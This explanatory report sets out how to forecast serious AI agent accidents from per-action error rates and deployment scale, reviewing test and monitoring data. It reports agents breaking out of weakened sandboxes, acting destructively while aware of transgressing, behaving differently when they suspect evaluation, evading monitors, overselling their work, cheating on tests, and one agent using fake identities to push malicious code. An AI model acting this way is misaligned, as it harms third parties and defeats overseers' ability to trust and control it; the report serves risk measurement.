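# Forecasting serious AI agent accidents from per-action error rates and deployment scale

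## What the estimate multiplies together

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with software tools. It takes an instruction, runs a command, sends a message or edits a record, reads the result, and repeats until it finishes or something stops it. Companies use agents to write and release software, deal with customers, make payments and look after databases, and agents can cause unintended damage in any of these jobs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an agent with remote access to its user's computer that made unintended changes to the system and left the computer unusable.

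Forecasts of such accidents start from exposure, the amount of activity in which an accident could happen. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, made the basic point before agents came into wide use: the potential costs of malfunctions grow as people use machine-learning systems more widely. To turn that into a number, a forecaster multiplies four quantities:

expected number of incidents with loss above x = N × a × b × q(x)

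N is the number of actions that agents take in a period, usually a year. The attempt rate, a, is the probability that an action is a destructive attempt. The pass-through rate, b, is the probability that such an attempt takes effect because nothing blocks it. The last term, q(x), is the probability that the loss from an incident, after any recovery, exceeds the amount x. N × a is the number of destructive attempts in the period, and N × a × b is the number of incidents of any size. The product a × b is the hazard, h, which is the probability that a given action causes an incident.

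The calculation covers only accidents. It excludes people who use agents to attack others and agents that seek power against their developers' wishes. Such adversaries change tactics when defences improve, so past frequencies are little help in predicting future ones.

### Actions, attempts and incidents

An action, or step, is one tool call, such as running a command, sending a message or changing a record. A run, sometimes called a trajectory, is everything an agent does on one task, from receiving the instruction to stopping. A run may contain hundreds of actions, so a forecaster who multiplies a per-run failure rate by the number of actions will overstate accidents by a factor of about the average run length in actions.

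An action is destructive, regardless of the model's intent, if it would damage data, systems, money or people and either falls outside what the user authorised or skips a needed check. An agent that is asked to clear a test database but deletes the live one has gone outside its authority. An agent that is allowed to issue refunds but sends a large one without looking up the order has skipped a check.

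The split between a and b comes from Bouke's *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), which defines the hazard of an out-of-scope effect as the probability of an out-of-scope attempt times the probability that the attempt produces its effect. Out-of-scope effects differ slightly from destructive actions, since they include reading a file outside the task, which may harm nobody, and exclude the careless refund, which costs money. The reason for the split still applies. Training and better instructions mainly affect a, and permissions and isolation mainly affect b, so a forecaster who knows only the product cannot tell which one a safeguard will change.

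The benchmark in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) measures a almost in isolation. The agent can reach every app in a simulated environment, and only the user's request determines which apps it may change. The benchmark flags any attempt to write to another app, whether or not the write succeeds, but never flags reading or logging in. Nothing in the standard set-up blocks these writes, so b is close to one. A company that put a permission check in front of the same apps might see a similar a and a much smaller b.

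The estimate is only similar to Bouke's product, which is exact when both probabilities refer to the same agent in the same circumstances. He warns against treating a as a fixed property of the agent and b as a fixed property of its surroundings. An agent that meets a refusal may try another route, which raises a, and the target it picks affects whether the attempt gets through. Multiplying an attempt rate from a test environment by a blocking rate from a company's own logs therefore gives an approximation that could be too high or too low.

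An incident is a destructive action that took effect, or a linked set of them. If an agent deletes forty tables one after another in a single run, that is one incident, and a raw log that records forty will inflate the count unless someone groups them. Ezell and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any event involving the use of an agent that directly or indirectly causes harm. Their examples include prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that redirects the agent, and which belongs with the attacks that the calculation leaves out. They also quote the OECD's term for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, an "AI hazard". Many blocked attempts would fit that description. (The OECD's hazard is an event, while h is a probability.)

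### The two loss thresholds

A serious incident costs more than $1 million or causes a death or serious injury. A catastrophic incident costs more than $1 billion or kills more than 50 people. Both thresholds are conventions, and legal thresholds differ.

The nearest legal counterpart to the higher threshold is in California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the developers of the largest AI models. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will play a substantial part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion of property damage or loss (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These figures match the higher threshold, but SB 53 counts serious injuries towards the 50. It also covers only certain kinds of conduct: giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear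 weapons; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; and evading the control of the developer or user. If an agent under ordinary supervision misread an instruction and destroyed $2 billion of a customer's records, the incident would meet the higher threshold but would probably fall outside the statute. SB 53 also defines a "critical safety incident", which includes loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims.

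The European Union's AI Act has no money threshold. European Commission's *Article 3* lists the outcomes that make an incident "serious": death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations under Union law that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. This list covers some incidents that the $1 million line would miss. An agent that exposed a few hundred medical files, for example, might cause little financial loss and still infringe such obligations. However, incidents are harder to count under this definition because "serious harm to property" has no figure attached. The Commission's guidance does provide a workable test for "serious injury" in the lower threshold. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the Commission interprets "serious harm to a person's health"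 as life-threatening illness, temporary or permanent impairment of the body, conditions that require or prolong a hospital stay, or medical intervention to prevent any of these.

### An invented example

Suppose a company's agents handle accounts and code, so the only losses are financial. Every number below is made up to show the arithmetic.

| Factor | Invented value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
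| N, actions in a year | 200 million | 200 million actions |
| a, attempt rate | 1 in 100,000 | 2,000 destructive attempts |
| b, pass-through rate | 1 in 20 | 100 incidents |
| q($1 million) | 1 in 500 | 0.2 serious incidents |

The company should expect 100 incidents a year, nearly all of them small, and one serious incident every five years on average. Its hazard is one incident per two million actions. Only the last row changes for catastrophic incidents. If one incident in a million cost more than $1 billion, the expected number of catastrophic incidents would be 0.0001 a year. For agents that could hurt people, q would be the probability that an incident exceeds either the cost threshold or the injury threshold.

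Because the factors are multiplied together, their errors multiply too. If a, b and q are each three times too low, the estimate is 27 times too low. This is the main reason to estimate each factor separately and state a range for it.

Averaging a and b across different kinds of agents can also make the estimate wrong. Suppose half of the company's actions come from agents with broad permissions, which make 18 destructive attempts per million actions and get 9 in 100 of them through. The other half come from tightly confined agents, which make 2 attempts per million and get 1 in 100 through. Averaged over the two halves, a is still 10 per million and b is still 5 in 100, but there are now 162 + 2 = 164 incidents instead of 100. The formula stays exact if b is the share of all attempts that get through, which here is 8.2 in 100, but not if b is an average over agents. It is safer to run the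 calculation for each kind of agent and add the results. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) warn more generally, in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, that multiplying the factors' averages understates the harm when the factors rise together. Their example is an attacker who makes harmful actions more likely, hides them and widens their reach all at once, but broad permissions can have a similar effect by accident.

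Test results can also mislead when used as estimates of a. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, object to calling a benchmark's failure frequency a probability, because the benchmark's designers choose how often each kind of dangerous request appears. For chatbots that refuse harmful requests, they propose multiplying the share of such requests that the model does not refuse by the share of real traffic that those requests make up. An attempt rate for agents needs the same correction. If every task in a test tempts the agent to make a particular mistake, the failure rate has to be multiplied by the share of real tasks in which that situation arises.

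### Expected count and the chance of at least one

The 0.2 in the example is the expected count of serious incidents per year, averaged over many imagined years. People often misread it as the probability of a serious incident in a given year, but an expected count can be 2, which is impossible for a probability.

To get from one to the other, write p for the probability that a single action leads to a loss above x, so that p = a × b × q(x). If the actions are independent, the probability that none of N actions does so is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. When p is tiny and N is large, that comes very close to exp(−N × p), and N × p is the expected count. Hence:

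probability of at least one incident above x = 1 − exp(−expected count)

This result comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events. For the company, it gives a probability of 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18% a year. When the expected count is small, the probability is nearly equal to it, so a count of 0.01 gives a probability of just under 1%. As the count grows, the probability rises more slowly, reaching 63% at a count of 1 and 95% at a count of 3. If the company took ten times as many actions with nothing else changed, its expected count would rise from 0.2 to 2, and its chance of a serious incident would rise from 18% to 86%.

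Bouke gives the same calculation for a group of agents. If each has probability F of at least one escape from its permitted scope, the probability that at least one of N agents escapes is 1 − (1 − F)^N. He adds that this assumes the agents fail independently. Agents that never communicate may still fail together because they share a model, an environment or an unusually hard task. If failures are not independent, the probability can lie anywhere from F, as for a single agent, to N × F or 1, whichever is smaller.

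The expected count doesn't require incidents to be independent, because averages add up whether or not events are linked. If all of the company's serious incidents came from faulty model updates, which arrived once in fifty years and caused ten separate serious incidents each time, the expected count would still be 0.2 a year. But the chance of at least one incident in a year would be about 2%, and a bad year would bring ten. A forecast should therefore state the expected count and treat the probability of at least one incident as a further step that depends on how agents fail together.

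### Where the method comes from

Aviation and road-safety authorities have long divided accidents or deaths by traffic to get rates such as accidents per million departures or deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. Multiplying a rate by next year's expected traffic gives a forecast of next year's total. This works well where traffic is heavy, records go back many years and vehicles change slowly.

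Nuclear engineers had too few reactor accidents to estimate their probability by counting, so they calculated it from the probabilities of an accident's parts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) traces this practice to the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, known as WASH-1400, which was the first to apply it systematically. The study combined event trees, which follow an initial fault forward through each safeguard that might stop it, with fault trees, which work backward from a failure to its causes. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a cascade of equipment failures and human errors, persuaded many that the older method of testing a plant against a fixed list of accidents had missed something. Modern probabilistic risk assessments of nuclear plants estimate the frequency of core damage, then the probability that containment fails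 and releases radioactivity, then the harm to people and land outside. An agent forecast follows much the same order, from the attempt to the failure of the barriers to the size of the loss.

Insurers estimate the number of claims separately from the size of each, then combine the two in frequency-severity models to get a distribution of total losses. Banks similarly calculate the expected loss on a loan as the probability that the borrower defaults, times the share of the debt that the bank then loses, times the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve but write in their own names, adapt this formula to agents: expected harm is the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times its "blast radius", the number of accounts, records or dollars within its reach. Their severity factor is lower when someone is likely to detect the action in time and be able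 to reverse it, which is why q(x) refers to the loss after recovery. Their formula gives an average amount of harm, whereas N × a × b × q(x) gives a number of events above a threshold. An average can look tolerable even when almost all of it comes from one very unlikely disaster, and counting events above a high threshold makes the risk of that disaster easier to see.

Research on AI risk in general has adopted the nuclear method but supplied few numbers for it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes using defined bands of likelihood instead of single figures where there is little historical data. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, finds that scenarios for catastrophic AI risk have become more sophisticated while methods for assigning probabilities to them remain limited. Agent accidents are easier to estimate than most AI risks,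 since large numbers of agents are already in use and their actions leave logs.

### Three assumptions

Forecasts usually assume that errors are independent, meaning that one agent's mistake doesn't change the probability that another agent is making the same mistake at that moment. The Poisson formula depends directly on this assumption. Forecasts also treat the distribution of losses as known, although a forecaster who has seen many small losses and hardly any large ones has to extrapolate q(x) to reach $1 million, and much further to reach $1 billion. Finally, a forecast for a future year must assume how fast reliability will improve. If agents take ten times as many actions, the number of incidents stays the same if the per-action rate a falls to a tenth of its value, but rises fivefold if a falls only by half.

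## How often agents take destructive actions, as measured

The attempt rate, a, is a probability per action, but hardly any studies have measured it that way. Bouke checked 102 evaluations of agent safety published between January 2025 and September 2026, and none reported all the data needed to estimate how the risk of an out-of-scope action builds up over a run. Developers and government institutes instead report the share of test cases, runs or sessions in which something went wrong. Their figures range from almost half of all runs to about one run in tens of thousands, and much of that spread comes from how people set up the measurements.

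### Tests before release

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report of test results, with each major Claude model. One of the tests is called the "destructive production eval", where "production" means the live systems that customers depend on. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an online summary of the results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had a failure rate of 0.8% on this test, compared with 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 25.0% for Opus 4.5, two older models. Anthropic also reran old transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent, and found Mythos Preview less destructive than Opus 4.6.

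The 0.8% figure is close to what a forecaster needs because the test covers almost only destructive actions. But it is a share of test cases, and ordinary work probably gives an agent far fewer chances to wreck a live system than the test does.

For some later models, Anthropic describes the results in words rather than numbers. It writes that reckless and destructive actions are "substantially reduced" in Opus 4.8 compared with Opus 4.7. In the card for Mythos 5, which *Claude Fable 5* reproduces, the company reports that the model still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals. Its analyses of the model's internal activity indicate that the model is aware the actions are transgressive as it takes them. If that is right, some destructive actions are not mistakes, and giving the agent more information about what it may touch will not prevent all of them.

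The newest numbers come from Anthropic's test of how often its models cross the boundary of a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain a program's effects. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox and set more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by getting out. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1%, the older Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5 in 39%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The result also bears on Fable 5.2, which Anthropic offers to all users, because it is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

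Mythos 5.2 crossed the boundary in more than 50 scenarios, enough that chance adds little uncertainty to the 3.1% rate. Applying that rate to ordinary work is much harder, because most of the scenarios combine a dead end with a way around it and most real tasks don't. Like any other test result, the rate has to be adjusted for how often those conditions occur in real use. If 1 in 1,000 real runs reached such a dead end (an invented figure), a 3.1% rate would mean about 3 boundary crossings per 100,000 real runs. Some of those crossings, such as reading a file outside the sandbox, would do no damage.

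Tests can also understate the rate of destructive actions. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often said they suspected they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, it will take destructive actions at a higher rate in real use than in the test.

### Ordinary office tasks

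Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, report a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea that looks much more like everyday work. Three agents, two using closed models and one using an open-weight model (which anyone can download and run), each attempted twelve routine tasks, such as welcoming new employees, handling refunds and booking flights. No attacker took part, but the testers left sensitive material where the agents could come across it. In one task, the files an agent needed for handover notes also contained passwords, health information and an API key, a code that gives a program access to a service.

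Each institute built its own version of the environment and ran every task ten times with each agent, for 720 runs in all. A fourth model simulated the user and graded the runs against yes-or-no criteria that the testers had written for each task. Some criteria covered whether the agent did the task correctly, and others whether it handled data safely.

Agents hit a limit in 17 runs, and in another 25 they never reached a point where any safety criterion applied. They broke at least one safety criterion in 287 (42%) of the remaining 678 runs. The rates for the three agents were 21%, 51% and 55%. These are data-handling failures, so they cannot be used to forecast database deletions. Some count as destructive actions, such as sending a customer's personal details to a partner company that should not have them. Others, such as retrieving more records than the task required, may harm nobody.

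Results also varied widely between tasks. In one task, a pushy customer asks about a late laptop and presses for the supplier's identity and prices, which the agent is not allowed to disclose. When the Singapore institute ran this task, two of the three agents met every criterion for correct work but broke a safety criterion in all ten runs. The third agent broke no safety criterion in its 60 runs across the six Singaporean tasks. For an agent that fails this consistently when pressed, the rate of leaks in real use depends almost entirely on how often customers ask for confidential information.

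### Runs with real internet access

An exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, went wrong and showed what agents may do on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026, in which agents from seven models had to work their way through a simulated network. AISI left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests.

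AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people or organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

The overall rate, 10 runs in 122 or 8.2%, combines models that behaved very differently. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, a rate of 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs. With so few events, chance alone makes these rates very uncertain. If the runs were independent, a 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5 would run from about 11% to 35%.

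The runs were not independent, though. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity by one agent. Since linked actions count as one incident, 19 far overstates the number of incidents, and even ten runs may overstate it.

The exercise was unusual in other ways. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way when they had the instructions they needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI also cannot be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real, and it declines to say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. The 21% therefore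 describes a persistent agent with an offensive task, few restraints and an open connection, and is a poor guide to agents doing routine work such as reconciling invoices.

### Monitoring of everyday use

Monitoring covers real work, and far more of it than any test. OpenAI has a model review its internal coding agents' runs after they finish and pass suspicious ones to people. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports figures that OpenAI released in March 2026. The system monitored tens of millions of runs over five months. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, and about 1,000 triggered the moderate level. The article has no figure for lower levels.

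If "tens of millions" means between 20 and 90 million, moderate alerts occurred about once every 20,000 to 90,000 runs. Many came from OpenAI's own red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke the agents, so the rate in ordinary work was lower. However, OpenAI cannot yet measure with confidence how many cases its monitor misses. The alerts also cover anything that seems inconsistent with the user's intent or company rules, much of which would cause no damage.

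The zero at the highest level is weak evidence about accidents, because OpenAI designed that level for rare, serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, rather than accidents. An agent that misread an instruction and deleted a valuable database might never trigger it. For the behaviour the level does cover, zero events in so many runs puts an upper limit on the rate but doesn't prove that it is zero.

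Outside OpenAI, researchers have found much higher rates in coding work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examines 8,600 real transcripts, some from a public dataset called SWE-chat and some from the researchers' own coding agents. Model judges searched the transcripts for monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission, and overselling, in which it makes overconfident or false claims about its work. They found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. Neither behaviour does damage directly, but weakened review can let a bad change through later, and an agent that hides an ongoing error gives the damage longer to spread.

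The 1.9% rate is at least 380 times OpenAI's rate of moderate alerts. Different agents and users could explain part of the gap, but different cut-offs probably explain more. A company whose staff investigate its alerts has good reason to set a high cut-off, while researchers with a few thousand transcripts can use a lower one. Nobody can say how much of the gap is real until both systems have scored the same sample.

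Lists of known incidents cannot show how often agents take destructive actions. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, maintained by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, catalogues 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. Of these, 18 come from METR's own capability tests, 24 from public documents and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its tests and included only the most interesting. Nobody knows how many runs produced the 44 cases, so they cannot be turned into a rate. Companies can use them to decide what kinds of failure to look for in their logs. For example, 25 of the cases combined overreach with deception.

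### Why the figures are not comparable

The choice of denominator can change a failure rate several-fold. When the Singapore institute ran its own six tasks, the open-weight agent met 87% of the individual safety criteria but met all of them in only 55% of runs, so the same behaviour gave a failure rate of 13% per criterion and 45% per run. Anthropic counts scenarios, AISI counts runs and the transcript researchers count sessions. An afternoon-long programming session with an agent may contain many times more actions than a short test case.

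Agents misbehave more often on tests designed to provoke failure. Bouke calculates from developers' own figures that agents coordinated outside their permitted scope about 47 times as often on tasks they never solved as on tasks they solved. He also describes a benchmark on which cheating fell from 54% to 9% when agents could abort. The misbehavior rate on a test with impossible tasks and no way to give up therefore depends heavily on the designers' choices. Most real tasks are possible, and a user can usually allow an agent to stop and ask.

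Testers also switch off safeguards. AISI did so to see what the models could do at their most capable, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes testing the model as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production. These results can be used to estimate a, but not the hazard, h.

Finally, models assign many of the labels, and their errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that 1 run in 10,000 contains a destructive attempt, and that a judge catches every attempt but also wrongly flags 1 harmless run in 1,000. It will flag about 11 of 10,000 runs, and 10 of those will be false alarms. In the transcript study, which found a rate of 1.9%, false alarms would account for about half of the result if the judge wrongly flagged 1 session in 100. When Baek and colleagues reviewed runs by hand, they found gaps in how their judge interpreted the criteria. Their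 simulated user also sometimes swapped roles with the agent. A forecaster who relies on model labels should have people check random samples of both flagged and unflagged runs.

### Converting a rate per run into a rate per action

Exposure, N, counts actions, so a rate per run needs converting before it can go into the formula. Let p be the probability that a run contains at least one destructive attempt, and let T be the number of actions in the run. If every action carries the same risk and actions are independent, the probability that a run contains no attempt is (1 − a)^T, as in the calculation for at least one incident. Setting this equal to 1 − p and solving for a gives:

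a = 1 − (1 − p)^(1/T)

Severe monitor evasion occurred in 1.9% of sessions. Assuming 100 actions per session, the per-action rate is a = 1 − 0.981^(1/100) = 0.000192, or one attempt per 5,200 actions. Dividing the session rate p by the number of actions T gives almost the same answer when p is this small, but underestimates the rate when p is large. For example, a failure rate of 42% in runs of 20 actions converts to 2.7% per action, while simple division gives 2.1%.

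The per-action rate depends as much on the length of the run as on the failure rate per run. Sessions of 50 actions each would give one attempt per 2,600 actions, and sessions of 400 would give one per 21,000. T also has to be the number of actions that agents took, which can be far below the number they were allowed. The Singapore institute stopped runs at 60 steps and the Korean institute stopped them at 150 messages, a different unit, but neither limit is an average length.

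An example from Bouke's model shows how large the error can be. Suppose an agent can make up to ten attempts at a task, and on each one it has a 10% chance of finishing properly and a 10% chance of escaping its permitted scope, either of which ends the run. It will escape in 44.6% of runs. Converting with T = 10 gives 5.7% per attempt instead of the true 10%, because most runs end well before the tenth attempt. The average run has 4.46 attempts, and dividing 44.6% by 4.46 gives 10%. A company with its own logs should skip the conversion and divide the number of runs that contain a destructive attempt by the total number of actions in all runs, counting each run only through its first destructive attempt.

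The assumption that every action is equally risky is also false. A command that changes a live database is far more likely to destroy something than reading a file is. An average rate per action still gives a usable expected count if the agents in the forecast read and write in roughly the same proportions as the agents measured.

The assumption that errors are independent is harder to defend. The two agents that leaked supplier information in every run of the laptop task were not making random errors at a steady rate per action. Other failures do look more random. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a 2026 paper described in a TinyFish newsletter essay, 14 models attempted each task five times, and agents often failed on a retry at a task they had already solved. Running each task several times is the only way to tell which pattern applies. If failures cluster in certain tasks,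 a rate per action will be badly wrong for any company whose tasks differ from those in the test.

If each run again has 100 actions, OpenAI's moderate alerts occurred once per 2 million to 9 million actions. The two measurements of coding agents in real use therefore differ by a factor of several hundred to nearly two thousand. The higher rate probably overstates destructive attempts, because it counts a behaviour that often does no damage. OpenAI's rate could be too low, because its monitor misses an unknown number of cases. Forecasts for coding agents should use both rates as the ends of a range until someone measures destructive attempts directly.

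| Measurement | Rate | Unit | What a forecaster can use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's destructive production test, Mythos Preview (*Reckless Agentic Behavior*) | 0.8% | Test cases | Comparing models on the same test; estimating a only after multiplying by the share of real runs with a similar opportunity |
| Anthropic's weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 (Help Net Security) | 3.1% | Scenarios, most of them unsolvable from inside | How often an agent crosses a boundary when it meets a dead end |
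| Singapore–Korea test (Baek and colleagues) | 42%; 21% to 55% by agent | Runs with at least one failure in data handling | Leaks in office work with sensitive files; no use for deletions |
| UK cyber exercise (AISI) | 8% overall; 21% for Mythos 5 | Runs with at least one unsanctioned action | A high-end case for agents with open internet access, hard tasks and few safeguards |
| Severe monitor evasion in coding (*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*) | 1.9% | Sessions | High-end value of a for coding agents |
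| OpenAI's moderate alerts (IT Brief UK) | About 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90,000 | Runs, including red-teaming | Low-end value of a for coding agents inside a company that monitors them |
| OpenAI's highest-severity alerts (IT Brief UK) | 0 in tens of millions | Runs | Upper limit on scheming-type behaviour that the monitor can detect; little use for accidents |
| Catalogue of 44 incidents (*Documented AI Agent Incidents*) | None | No denominator | Deciding which failures to search for in logs |

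## Estimating rates too low to have been observed

The lowest rate measured so far is about one run in 90,000. The most damaging actions, such as erasing a customer's live database and its backups, are probably much rarer, so a test of a few thousand scenarios will almost never produce one. Forecasters can still learn about such rates by calculating how high a rate could be given that no event has occurred yet, extrapolating from the test cases that came closest to failure, or running a new model on a large sample of past work before release.

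### What a clean record rules out

If runs are independent and each has the same probability p of a destructive action, n runs contain none with probability (1 − p)^n, as in the earlier calculations. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on an event's rate is about 3 divided by the number of runs completed without one. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Ten million runs without an event give an upper bound of 3 in 10 million. If agents then complete a billion runs in a year, that record is still compatible with 300 events that year.

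The bound is a worst case, not a best guess. One common convention for a central estimate adds half an event to the count, which turns zero in 10 million runs into 1 in 20 million, or 50 events in a billion runs. When the count is zero, the added half determines the whole estimate, so a forecast should state the bound as well. Yu and colleagues found that safety benchmarks typically report only a single figure, with no confidence interval.

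A short record without failures can't rule out a high failure rate. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examines a policy that lets an agent act without approval once a person has approved ten of its actions in a row. After ten clean trials, the exact formula gives a 95% upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. About 600 clean trials would lower the bound to 0.5%, but an agent failing at that rate would still be expected to fail five times in 1,000 unattended actions, with a 99.3% chance of at least one failure.

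By the same formula, showing that a rate is below p takes about 3/p runs without an event. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on networks, therefore calls for a few hundred runs per condition to support a claim that damage occurs less than 1% of the time. Estimating the rate itself takes far more runs. A 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 20% of the rate requires about 96 events, since (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96.

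| Rate per run | Clean runs needed to show the rate is lower | Runs needed to measure the rate to within 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 96,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 9.6 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 960 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 96 billion |

Developers of self-driving cars faced this problem a decade ago. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse than human drivers. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take the same fleet about 500 years and 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock recommended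 pilot programmes and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

Agents build up a safety record much faster than test cars because thousands can run at once. But a developer who wants the upper bound on next year's count to be below one event needs three times as many accident-free runs as its agents will complete next year. Developers also replace their models every few months, and the old model's record is weak evidence about the new one unless the two behave alike.

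The conditions of the test matter as much as its length. Ten runs of the same task are not ten independent trials if the agent tends to do the same thing each time. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that if a human reviewer stopped the bad actions, a clean record reflects the reviewer's performance as well as the agent's. The operator needs to know the failure rate without the reviewer.

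The rule of three also applies only to a kind of failure that the tester is looking for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the combined probability of all failure types that testing has not yet found. It builds on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, which divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of runs. The estimate uses types seen once because a test that keeps producing new types has probably not found them all. Twelve such types in 3,000 sessions would suggest that about 0.4% of future sessions will contain a failure type not yet recorded. The paper adds an upper confidence bound that remains valid however often testers check it, and tests it in simulations that draw 3,000 sessions at a time from 4,961 real coding sessions.

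### Extrapolating from the worst test cases

Some test cases come much closer to failure than others, and a count of zero failures leaves out that useful information. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic, uses it to forecast failures that have not happened yet.

The estimate starts with each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that produces the behaviour once in 1,000 tries will look safe in almost any single trial. Researchers can estimate the probability by sampling many responses or, with less compute, by calculating the probability the model assigns to a specific bad output.

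Next, they convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten prompts with the highest scores. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives reason to expect that these scores will lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. They fit that line and extend it to prompts rarer than any in the test.

On these scales, a straight line means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies log p by a constant factor. Suppose that the elicitation probability is 10^−6 for the 1-in-100 prompt and 10^−4 for the 1-in-1,000 prompt (invented figures). The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast shrinks it by another third at each further step. The probability is then about 1 in 460 for the 1-in-10,000 prompt, 1 in 60 for the 1-in-100,000 prompt, and 1 in 15 for the one-in-a-million prompt.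 A test of 1,000 prompts might well show no failures, even though a deployment of a million would include a prompt that fails fairly often.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

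Accident forecasts depend more on aggregate risk, the researchers' term for the probability that at least one response among n prompts shows the behaviour, than on the single worst prompt. When they extrapolated from 1,000 prompts, their forecasts of aggregate risk missed by a factor of about 20 on average. They extrapolated across at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 10,000 tests to a billion runs would take five.

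The second experiment in the study is closer to what agents do. The researchers gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions and asked multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Choosing an option on a questionnaire is still very different from running a command, and nobody has published a similar check on destructive actions by agents in real use. Such a check would require repeating each whole task many times to estimate its elicitation probability, although a tester could stop repeating tasks that are clearly not among the ten worst.

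Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain when the extrapolation goes wrong. Noise tends to make forecasts slightly too high. Forecasts are too low if the scores rise faster than a straight line, and they can be far too low if real use includes a rare kind of input that the test set happens to lack. In their simple example, a game-playing agent has to avoid traps. Only 0.15% of the game's layouts are full of traps, so a test of 96 layouts usually contains none of them, while a deployment of 1,920 contains about three.

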